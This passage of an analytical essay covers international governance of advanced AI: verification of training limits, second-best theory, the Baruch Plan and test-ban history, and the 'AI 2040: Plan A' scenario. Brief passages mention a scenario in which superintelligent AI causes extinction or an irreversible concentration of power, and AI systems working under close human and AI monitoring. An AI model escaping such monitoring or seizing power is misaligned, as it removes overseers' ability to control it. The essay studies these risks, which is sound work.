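| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable | Better, but becoming harder |
| They can check compliance easily, publicly and fast | Unfavourable | Better for data centres, poor for software |
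| Neither loses much if the other cheats | Unfavourable | Worse |
| Neither gains much by cheating | Unfavourable | Still unfavourable |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. China also signed the joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States did not. Dafoe's condition requires each side to recognise the danger and also to believe that it would gain little by acting alone.

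Trust has fallen since Dafoe wrote. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, and in 2025 the two countries fought over tariffs and rare earths. Even so, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for more cooperation between them. It also warns that joint safety research carries risks. One obvious risk is that a researcher who explains how to secure a model may reveal how it works.

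Compliance has become easier to define because lawmakers now set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual calculations). A Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup>. Two countries could quickly adopt such a threshold. But developers now improve models in several ways after the main training run, for example by having them practise on problems and rewarding good solutions. An agreement that counted only the computation in the main run would miss much of what makes new models powerful.

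The condition on losses from cheating now looks harder to meet, because American and Chinese developers are closer in capability and the technology is nearer to having decisive effects. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. A rival that is only slightly behind may be able to take the lead with a few months of cheating. Dafoe thought cooperation would be easier if near-term systems were predictably too weak to transform the world, but few governments could count on that now.

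The gain from cheating is the hardest condition to improve, though a leader might reduce it by sharing some of its advances in return for restraint. Game theorists have found that such sharing can work in some cases where paying the laggard would not. Success depends heavily on the size of the leader's advantage, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large.

History gives limited reason to expect states to agree to restrict advanced AI. Sceptics point out that great powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful weapon unless they had a substitute. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences, but both could still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. A state that limits advanced AI may have no comparable substitute.

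Together, the scores suggest that an agreement relying on goodwill would probably fail. Governments can improve verification more than any other condition by spending money. Better verification would also help with the last two conditions, because faster detection gives a victim more time to respond and reduces the gain from cheating.

### What inspectors can check

If inspectors can measure what a rival is doing, they don't have to decide whether it is trustworthy. A large training run is easier to measure than most military secrets because it needs so much equipment.

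A 90-day training run that reached a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip over the 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. With newer chips a developer would need fewer, but the installation would still be large.

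#### Chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines and memory needed to produce them, so inspectors could start at the factory. They could record each chip's serial number and destination, then visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. They would need to check only a random sample. If 1% of a million registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

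This check works only for registered chips. A state might have bought others before the agreement, smuggled them in or made them in a secret factory. Inspectors can compare production records with sales, but even a small error could leave enough chips for the prohibited run uncounted. If a country has 5 million chips and the estimate could be off by 1%, inspectors can't account for as many as 50,000, which is more than the run requires.

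#### Data centres

A state would struggle to hide a single 45-megawatt data centre for long, because satellites can spot large construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know which customers use that much power. It might do better with ten sites of 4.5 megawatts, which would look like ordinary commercial buildings. But training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, and each additional site has employees and neighbours who could report it.

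The time a secret project takes matters as much as its size. With 5,000 hidden H100s, a state would need about 19 months to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If intelligence agencies, inspectors and whistleblowers together had a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, they would have an 86% chance of discovering it before it finished. With 32,000 hidden chips, the state would finish in three months, and the chance of discovery would be 27%.

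In the prisoner's dilemma between the two states, cheating on a cooperative partner gained 3 points. Given these chances of discovery, other countries would need to threaten a penalty of about 3.5 points to deter the slow project and about 11 to deter the fast one. Better training methods, like more hidden chips, make cheating harder to detect. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given capability, the 5,000 chips would produce it in nine and a half months, and the chance of discovery would fall to 63%. The parties would also have to lower the limit to keep the same capability out of reach.

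#### Workloads

A declared data centre full of registered chips can look much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Inspectors could physically restrict the connections between groups of chips, since a large training run has to move huge amounts of data between them and many ordinary uses do not. The restriction is simple to check, but it slows down some permitted work.

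Inspectors can also check samples of the work. During a permitted run, the operator saves copies of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors later choose some stages at random, repeat the calculations on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. If the operator has falsified 2% of the stages, inspectors who repeat 100 of them have about an 87% chance of catching at least one.

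The operator would not want foreign inspectors to leave with a copy of the model, so the sealed computer would have to reveal only whether the results match. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* considers this kind of privacy-preserving computation, among other tools, and concludes that there are workable approaches to verifying international agreements on AI.

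### What remains unsolved

The two states would first have to agree on a computer that both can trust. Each would suspect the other of hiding a transmitter in the equipment or a flaw in the chip. They could build the machine together, or buy parts at random from the open market and let both sides take some apart. Even then, the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different chips, so inspectors need a tolerance that allows for these differences but is too narrow for a cheat to exploit.

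False alarms are a related problem. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest workloads, inspectors who run it on 1,000 honest workloads a year will get about ten false alarms. Officials may come to ignore the alarms or, worse, treat one as proof of cheating. A treaty therefore needs a way to investigate suspicious results privately before anyone announces a breach.

The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. A developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and then train it on its best answers. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which closely resembles serving customers. An inspector who can recognise a conventional training run may miss this one. Counting every operation in a data centre would cover this kind of training, but the parties would then have to limit ordinary business as well.

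The Oxford Martin School expects some activities to face both technical and political barriers, particularly the detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A drone, for example, is small and mobile and may receive new software minutes after an inspector leaves, and no army wants a rival to examine it closely. The two states would therefore be wise to begin with large data centres, even if they worry more about the weapons.

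More pessimistic analysts doubt that technology can solve all the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI. They may be right about undeclared chips, since even a perfect test of known computers wouldn't detect unknown ones. But states only need enough verification to discover a serious violation while there is still time to respond. How much is enough depends on how quickly a violator could gain a decisive advantage, so a scheme that would be adequate with two years' warning may be useless if there are only two months.

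The Oxford Martin School also finds that near-term research and state policy can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing the costs of verification and the security concerns it raises. In Wiens's terms, this investment brings more treaties within the frontier. The two governments could fund this work without agreeing on any limit. They could, for instance, let engineers from both countries attack a prototype inspection device and publish the faults they find. Installing verification equipment in new data centres would probably be cheaper than adding it later. If a government waits for trust before funding this work, it may be unable to verify compliance when it is ready to agree to a treaty.

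### Public and expert opinion

Even a treaty that inspectors can verify needs political support. Dafoe treated public opinion as a powerful force in technology policy, citing bans on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. His example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, shows how suddenly opinion can change. American intelligence agencies knew of the Soviet programme's progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was insignificant. But within months, public alarm had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. An AI shock could similarly create support for limiting training runs, or for a faster race to develop AI.

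In a survey of AI researchers that Dafoe cited in 2018, most respondents thought superhuman AI was likely to be beneficial. But most also gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad on balance or worse, and at least a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. These answers support the view that an agreement could serve everyone's interests. They are weaker evidence that researchers would support any particular agreement, since a researcher who fears extinction may still believe that a treaty would fail or that the wrong country would break it.

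Dafoe proposed scenario-based surveys, which suit this problem well. A pollster could ask one random group whether their country should limit its training runs, a second whether it should do so if its rival does, and a third whether it should do so if inspectors can also check the rival's compliance. If support were 35%, 55% and 70%, a government would learn that verification added 15 points of support. It should still discount the result, because people who approve of inspections in a poll may object when foreign inspectors arrive at a data centre in their town.

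## What goes wrong when a design ignores its constraints

When one part of an ideal design is infeasible, building the rest can be worse than building none of it. Suppose the two rival states want equal limits on training runs, free trade in chips and a joint inspectorate, but one legislature refuses to admit inspectors. If the states adopt the limits and free trade anyway, each can buy as many chips as it likes, and nobody checks how it uses them. They might have been safer keeping their old export controls and making no agreement.

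### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when some conditions for an ideal can't be met, meeting more of the others can do harm. Economists already knew that perfectly competitive markets would be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Real markets never meet all the conditions for this, and it had seemed sensible for governments to meet as many as they could. But suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and the government can't tax the pollution. A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, to keep the price high. If the government breaks it up, the new firms will produce more and pollute the river more, and the damage may outweigh the benefit of cheaper goods.

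Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from the economics. A designer sets the values of n variables, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, such as the strictness of licences and the number of inspections. A function F measures how good the result is, and a constraint G = 0 describes which combinations are possible. Write F<sub>i</sub> and G<sub>i</sub> for how much F and G change when x<sub>i</sub> rises slightly. At the ideal point, every variable satisfies

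F<sub>i</sub>/F<sub>n</sub> = G<sub>i</sub>/G<sub>n</sub>.

The left side is how much of x<sub>n</sub> it would be worth giving up for a little more of x<sub>i</sub>, and the right side is how much the designer actually has to give up. If the two sides differed, she could improve the result by trading some of one variable for the other. Suppose some obstacle forces the first variable off this condition, so that F<sub>1</sub>/F<sub>n</sub> = k × G<sub>1</sub>/G<sub>n</sub>, where k is not 1. At the best point she can still reach, the conditions for the other variables generally fail too. She could still satisfy them, but the result would usually be worse. She can't tell from the theorem alone whether the other variables should go up or down.

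Sen's wine drinker, who likes red best but prefers white to a mixture of the two, is a simple example. But few people would expect the mixture to taste almost as good as red. Wiens points out that the theorem also covers cases where getting close to the ideal looks safe, because a small change in the design makes only a small difference to its value.

Wiens also applies the theorem to principles. If a society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not assume that the ideal balance between freedom and security is still right. Dafoe's two principles, security and autonomy, are open to the same argument. Two states that must tolerate more secrecy than they would like may be wise to develop AI more slowly, giving up more wealth for safety than they would in an ideal world.

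### A licensing rule with one state outside

In a hypothetical example, companies run 100 large AI projects in a group of states that is considering a licensing rule. Without licences, each project has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year. A light rule would reduce this to 0.6% and a strict rule to 0.2%. If every state in the world joins, companies cannot move their projects elsewhere, so the strict rule is best.

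Now suppose one large state stays out and welcomes foreign companies. Ten projects would move there to escape the light rule, and 60 to escape the strict one. A project that moves has a 2% chance of an accident, because inspectors can't reach it and it has to compete with local firms that are in a hurry.

| Rule | Expected accidents a year if all states join | Projects that move if one state stays out | Expected accidents a year if one state stays out |
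| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No licences | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Light | 0.60 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Strict | 0.20 | 60 | 1.28 |

Under the strict rule, the 40 projects that stay cause 0.08 accidents a year, and the 60 that leave cause 1.2. The world would be safer with no rule, even though regulators in the member states could truthfully report that the companies they license had never been safer. The strict rule is better than the light one only if fewer than 30 projects would move, and better than no rule only if fewer than about 44 would. How easily companies can move is therefore the most important fact to know when choosing a rule, but a designer who assumed that every state would join had no reason to find it out.

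The member states may also need to depart from the ideal on trade. If every state joined, they would probably want free trade in chips, but with one state outside, they could refuse to sell chips to it. Suppose that, as a result, only three projects moved under the light rule and only 20 under the strict one. Expected accidents would then be 0.64 a year under the light rule and 0.56 under the strict one, and the strict rule would be best again. The restriction would be a fault in an ideal world, but here it partly offsets another fault, the absence of one state. But it might lead the outside state to build its own chip industry, which would leave the member states with less influence over it than before.

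### When the theorem does not apply

The remaining conditions can stay desirable, but according to *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, only if both the measure of value and the limit on what is possible are separable. Roughly, a feature's value and its effect on what is possible must not depend on the other features. The licensing rule fails this test because the value of strictness depends on how many companies can leave. A rule that every data centre must have a tested way to shut down a model could pass. If complying is so cheap that no company would move to avoid it, the member states should adopt the rule regardless of which countries stay out.

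Wiens adds that some constraints, such as a smaller budget, call for only the adjustments people would expect. An inspectorate that loses half its money will make fewer visits and buy fewer satellite images, but it should still divide its spending so that the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good.

The theorem also concerns trade-offs between features, so the best available design may still share some features with the ideal. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens* goes further and argues that, in one sense, people should get as close to the ideal as they can. If they describe their options by things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best available option is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. This works only if the measure of closeness gives each good its proper weight, and then "closest" means little more than "best".

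*Assessing ideal theories* (Wiens 2016) concludes that the theory of second best does not defeat the general view that reformers should aim at an ideal, but that it does require ideal theorists to study causes and effects they have usually left to others. For the licensing rule, that means studying where companies would go.

None of this favours leaving things as they are. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that governments that know too little to work out the second best should follow the rules for the ideal case. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* gives an example in which this advice does great damage, and finds no general presumption in favour of any specific policy, including the status quo. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) also criticised general rules for piecemeal improvement. He thought practical advice needed narrower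 aims than the welfare of a whole community. For instance, a regulator could ask the narrower but still difficult question of whether a licence would reduce accidents over the next five years.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed inspections alone would not be enough. Their proposal, the model for the strongest of Dafoe's four bodies, was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's supply of uranium and other bomb materials, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on all work with military uses. States could still run power plants with "denatured" fuel, which experts then wrongly believed nobody could use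 in a bomb.

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, so it depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its proposal. He introduced the revised plan on 14 June 1946 in a speech that opened, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

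| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines and plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority runs only the dangerous activities, and licenses or inspects the rest | States keep them |
| First step | States exchange information in stages | The Soviet Union reveals its resources | States ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over last | The United States gives up little in the early stages | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
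| Punishment | Little emphasis | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | No veto on atomic matters | Veto kept |

Baruch's most damaging change was probably the order of the steps. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the survey of Soviet resources as a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan was just as one-sided, since it required the United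 States to disarm almost at once with no strong way to check that others had not started building bombs.

The two sides argued much of the time about the veto, which mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the American public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he had little room to give it up.

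In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons worldwide rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Whether the plan could have succeeded

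Some historians think Baruch designed the plan to fail. Shane Maddock records the view that it was an obvious propaganda ploy. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe's account is somewhere between the two. Baruch and his team seem to have believed that their plan was the best the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. By mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, so that the public would blame the Soviet Union for the failure. The Soviet Union also wanted to embarrass the United States, and to learn about the American programme.

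Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. On the American side, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and officials who believed him saw no urgent need for a deal. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years.

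Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better drafting would have saved the plan. They think control might have succeeded only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two powers had been equally strong, or if leaders had been far more worried about an arms race.

The Baruch Plan is still a good illustration of the second best. If both powers had trusted the authority, guaranteed punishment would have been a sensible deterrent to cheating. But in 1946 the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, so the same rule would have let them authorise an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Baruch strengthened one part of the ideal when another part, a body that both sides considered neutral, was missing. His changes also made the plan easier to accept in Washington and harder to accept in Moscow, a common problem when a government has to satisfy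 both its own legislature and a rival.

AI looks harder to control than atomic energy. Private companies lead the work, many countries have the relevant knowledge, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is doing. A state that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but nobody knows of a comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and knew more about each other.

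### The test ban of 1963

Seventeen years after Baruch's speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had first tried to ban all tests. But a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell the two apart. The United States had lowered its demand to seven a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

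Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors and no international authority. No party had to give up weapons, and any party could leave with three months' notice. The United States Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not end the arms race. The three countries moved their tests underground and continued building weapons. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty would be a failure if judged by Baruch's aim of keeping atomic weapons out of national hands.

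The test ban's modesty only partly explains its success, because circumstances had also changed since 1946. By 1963 both superpowers had large arsenals, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the year before. A test ban in 1946 would have been just as modest, but Stalin would surely have rejected it, because only the United States had the bomb and a ban would have protected its monopoly.

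Even so, the comparison supports the view that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) reaches this conclusion by applying the history to superintelligence. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws a similar contrast between the Baruch Plan and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s. The treaties from those talks did not cut arsenals, but they prepared the way for later ones that did. ControlAI also describes the power that states give up in arms control as largely symbolic. That is hard to accept in the Soviet case, since a survey of Soviet atomic facilities would have given the American air force a list of targets.

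For the two states, the nearest equivalent to the test ban would be a limit on AI work in data centres large enough for each side to detect on its own. The limit would not cover small sites, just as the test ban did not cover underground tests. Its effectiveness would depend on whether developers could do the dangerous work at small sites.

### Objections from Nozick and Popper

Some critics think ideal designs are dangerous even when they are feasible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick listed dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. If not, a designer who builds institutions around one picture of the good life will make many people miserable. The problem grows with the number of people, and some philosophers expect the long-term future to contain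 vastly more people than the present.

Defenders of AI ideal governance reply that designers can plan institutions without telling anyone how to live. Designers can also make freedom itself the ideal, and Karnofsky's poll suggests that people like this kind of utopia best. Nozick similarly proposed a framework in which people may found their own communities and leave when they wish.

This is a good reply about private life, but it is less convincing about AI itself, because some choices affect everyone. If one community wants to build superintelligence and its neighbours think this could kill them, no framework can give both what they want. A designer can still reduce the conflict by limiting the central body to the few activities that endanger outsiders. The communities would have to agree on a limit for training runs, but not on religion, taxes or what schools should teach.

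The philosopher Karl Popper called utopianism an "all too attractive theory" and thought that pursuing it leads to violence. In his view, people can't settle by argument alone which final goal is right, so those who are determined to reach one have to defeat or silence those who want another. He thought they also have to suppress criticism for years, because an ideal society takes a long time to build.

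This worry is more serious for AI because extreme stakes can make great harm seem acceptable. Suppose a planner believes that her design would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, so a war that killed 10 million to impose the design would look justified. If the true reduction is only a tenth of a point, the design would save 8 million lives on average, and the war would do more harm than good. The deaths in the war are nearly certain, but the planner can hardly measure the benefit, and she is likely to overestimate it if she loves the design.

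Defenders again answer that people can revise the ideal as they learn. They add that imagining an ideal can make people more rational, as thought experiments do in philosophy, by showing how hard it is to satisfy several wishes at once. Both points are reasonable for researchers, who can easily revise a paper. They are less reassuring when a government has already imprisoned people for the sake of the plan, because to revise it the government would have to admit that it imprisoned them for nothing.

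The history of the Baruch Plan includes an example of what Popper feared. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot said the United States should threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how Bertrand Russell, who was friendly to pacifism and socialism, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. But as one audience member recalled it, Russell's argument came more from fear of a much worse war than from any vision of a perfect society. Giving up ideals would not remove the danger, because people who think only about preventing catastrophe can also justify terrible acts by their expected benefits. A rule that forbids some acts whatever the expected benefit, such as Simmons's test of permissibility, addresses the danger more directly.

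### The cost of looking strange

Ideal designs for advanced AI can also sound like science fiction, and so discredit the people who propose them. One defender of the field at first said little about this, except that weird theories may well be ineffective. A critic replied online that almost any detailed theory would have this problem, and worried that hostile articles would put off possible collaborators while AI safety was struggling for respectability.

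The defender answered that theories about the nearer future, such as the future of work, need not sound strange. The critic replied that existing institutes already study topics like retraining drivers or choosing a company's board, and that even ordinary topics soon become odd when the research deals with the long-term future. Someone who studies the future of work has to ask, for instance, whether digital workers should be legal persons. Research on preventing an arms race needs much less speculation of this kind.

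The defender then conceded that he had not taken the problem seriously enough, though he suspected that he and the critic still disagreed slightly about its extent. He maintained that ideal governance adds something to existing work because it considers the values at stake. He recommended the paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn as an example of how to treat strange questions analytically. The critic turned out to support research on institutional design.

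Which proposals sound strange can change quickly. Before August 1945, few people outside the secret atomic projects could have discussed an international authority that owned the world's uranium. By March 1946, a State Department committee had proposed one. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had their ideas ready at such a moment. A researcher can reduce the risk that stranger designs pose to her reputation by publishing them in technical detail for specialists and starting with an inspection scheme when she speaks to a minister.

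### When a safety body becomes a means of domination

A design that works as intended can also do harm. Dafoe puts "robust totalitarianism" first in his list of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He has in mind a government that uses lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere to take power from the public and keep it. A central body that enforced limits on AI worldwide might want several of the same tools, because it would need to watch for secret projects, find out whether officials were lying about them, and overpower anyone who refused to stop.

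An atomic authority that became tyrannical could have threatened cities, but to govern them it would still have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. An authority with very capable AI might not need such people.

The Soviet Union raised a form of this objection in 1946. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. The Acheson-Lilienthal report's safeguard against such a risk was to spread the authority's reactors and other plants among many countries, so that if the authority collapsed or one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants too.

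Designers of a joint AI agency could spread its data centres in the same way, but this would protect the members less well. A thief can copy a trained model but not a reactor, so a faction might take the agency's best system without seizing a building. Spreading the data centres would also have a drawback if the agency broke up, because every state with one would start the new race with advanced equipment and trained staff.

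Another safeguard is to require several parties to approve any use of the agency's most powerful systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose five states each hold a key and act independently. Each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of a faction that wants to misuse the systems, and a 90% chance of approving their use in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that the faction can misuse the systems | Chance that the agency can act in an emergency |
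| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring all five keys gives every state a veto, which is what the Soviet Union wanted. It almost rules out domination, but the agency would fail to act in two out of five emergencies. Requiring three keys looks much better on both counts. But if three of the five states are close allies that always act together, whoever controls the alliance controls the agency, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.9% to 10%. The Soviet Union had reason to expect something similar in 1946, when ten of the commission's twelve members voted with the United States.

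## AI 2040: Plan A, a full design with one idealised actor

A designer who idealises only one party can ask what a good outcome would look like while still taking most constraints seriously. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, did this in July 2026 with AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the plan's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The group had earlier published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power.

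*AI 2040*, the post in which the AI Futures Project announced its new scenario, calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. It describes what the group thinks should happen and considers plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not act.

### One wise country

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the material, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American government has unusual foresight and makes only good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests, and other countries try to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. The plan can therefore assume a wise American president, but its terms have to be ones that a self-interested Chinese government would accept.

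"AI 2040: Plan A" idealises less than Dafoe, who assumed that all the parties could cooperate sufficiently. In Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's terms, it estimates how likely the plan is to succeed if the American government tries. It tests whether one determined government could reach an agreement with a suspicious rival, verify compliance, and withstand some cheating.

The method leaves out how the United States would come to attempt the plan. The government would have to keep making good decisions from 2029 to 2040, through three presidential terms, and Congress would have to support them while some of the country's richest companies lost money. "AI 2040: Plan A" explains part of this with AI forecasting tools, which become so reliable during the 2030s that voters and politicians use them to choose policies. But the tools become reliable too late to explain the 2029 decision to start the plan.

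Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, complained that readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors say they wish they had done better here and point to a separate list of their assumptions. McPherson and Plunkett would approve of such a list.

"AI 2040: Plan A" also says that writing a full story exposed contradictions, because ideas that seemed good alone often conflicted with another part. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks that so much detail creates a false sense of coherence. Both claims may be right, because writers can find conflicts between parts of a story by working it out, but they can't find out whether its economics or politics are true.

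### The agreement with China

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president sees that the United States can't control the technology while racing to develop it, and offers China a joint system of regulation. The authors would prefer an earlier start. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI systems are already doing most AI research.

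China has two reasons to accept the deal. Its leaders also fear social disruption and can't rule out extinction, and they would gain from an enforced tie because they are losing the race. Tom Davidson, a sympathetic critic of the plan, gives the scenario's figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power and China has 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%. America's advantage would therefore shrink from ten to one to less than two to one, which makes the deal more attractive to China but harder for the United States to accept.

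The two governments begin with new chips. They order the few companies that design advanced AI chips (such as Nvidia and Huawei) and the few that make them (such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC) to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to monitor them.

The two governments then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the total. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country install and check monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

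Kokotajlo bases the deal on four principles:

- Buy time, so that AI improves steadily instead of in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast.
- Make research fully transparent. Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
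- Keep the progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal returns everyone to roughly the computing power they had before it.

Reversibility leads to the strangest part of the design. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one country breaks the deal, the other cuts off permission and destroys the data centres. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

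Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies and the others check what it is doing, without a world regulator. Kokotajlo compares this with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly although they had recently been enemies and still spied on each other. He expects hundreds of officials to be in touch every day, which is a much heavier commitment than just signing a treaty.

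### From a rising ceiling to a handover

From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models in the monitored data centres. The models may not exceed a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Most progress comes from adding chips, because regulators heavily restrict new algorithms. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they have little say in decisions.

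In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. Life still changes very quickly. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year, partly because unequal growth could start another arms race. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years.

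In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. According to Alexander, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. A 64-fold rise in two years is far outside economic experience, and "AI 2040: Plan A" acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year.

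Meanwhile, billions of AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems watch them closely. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. If they don't, the two governments can extend the halt indefinitely.

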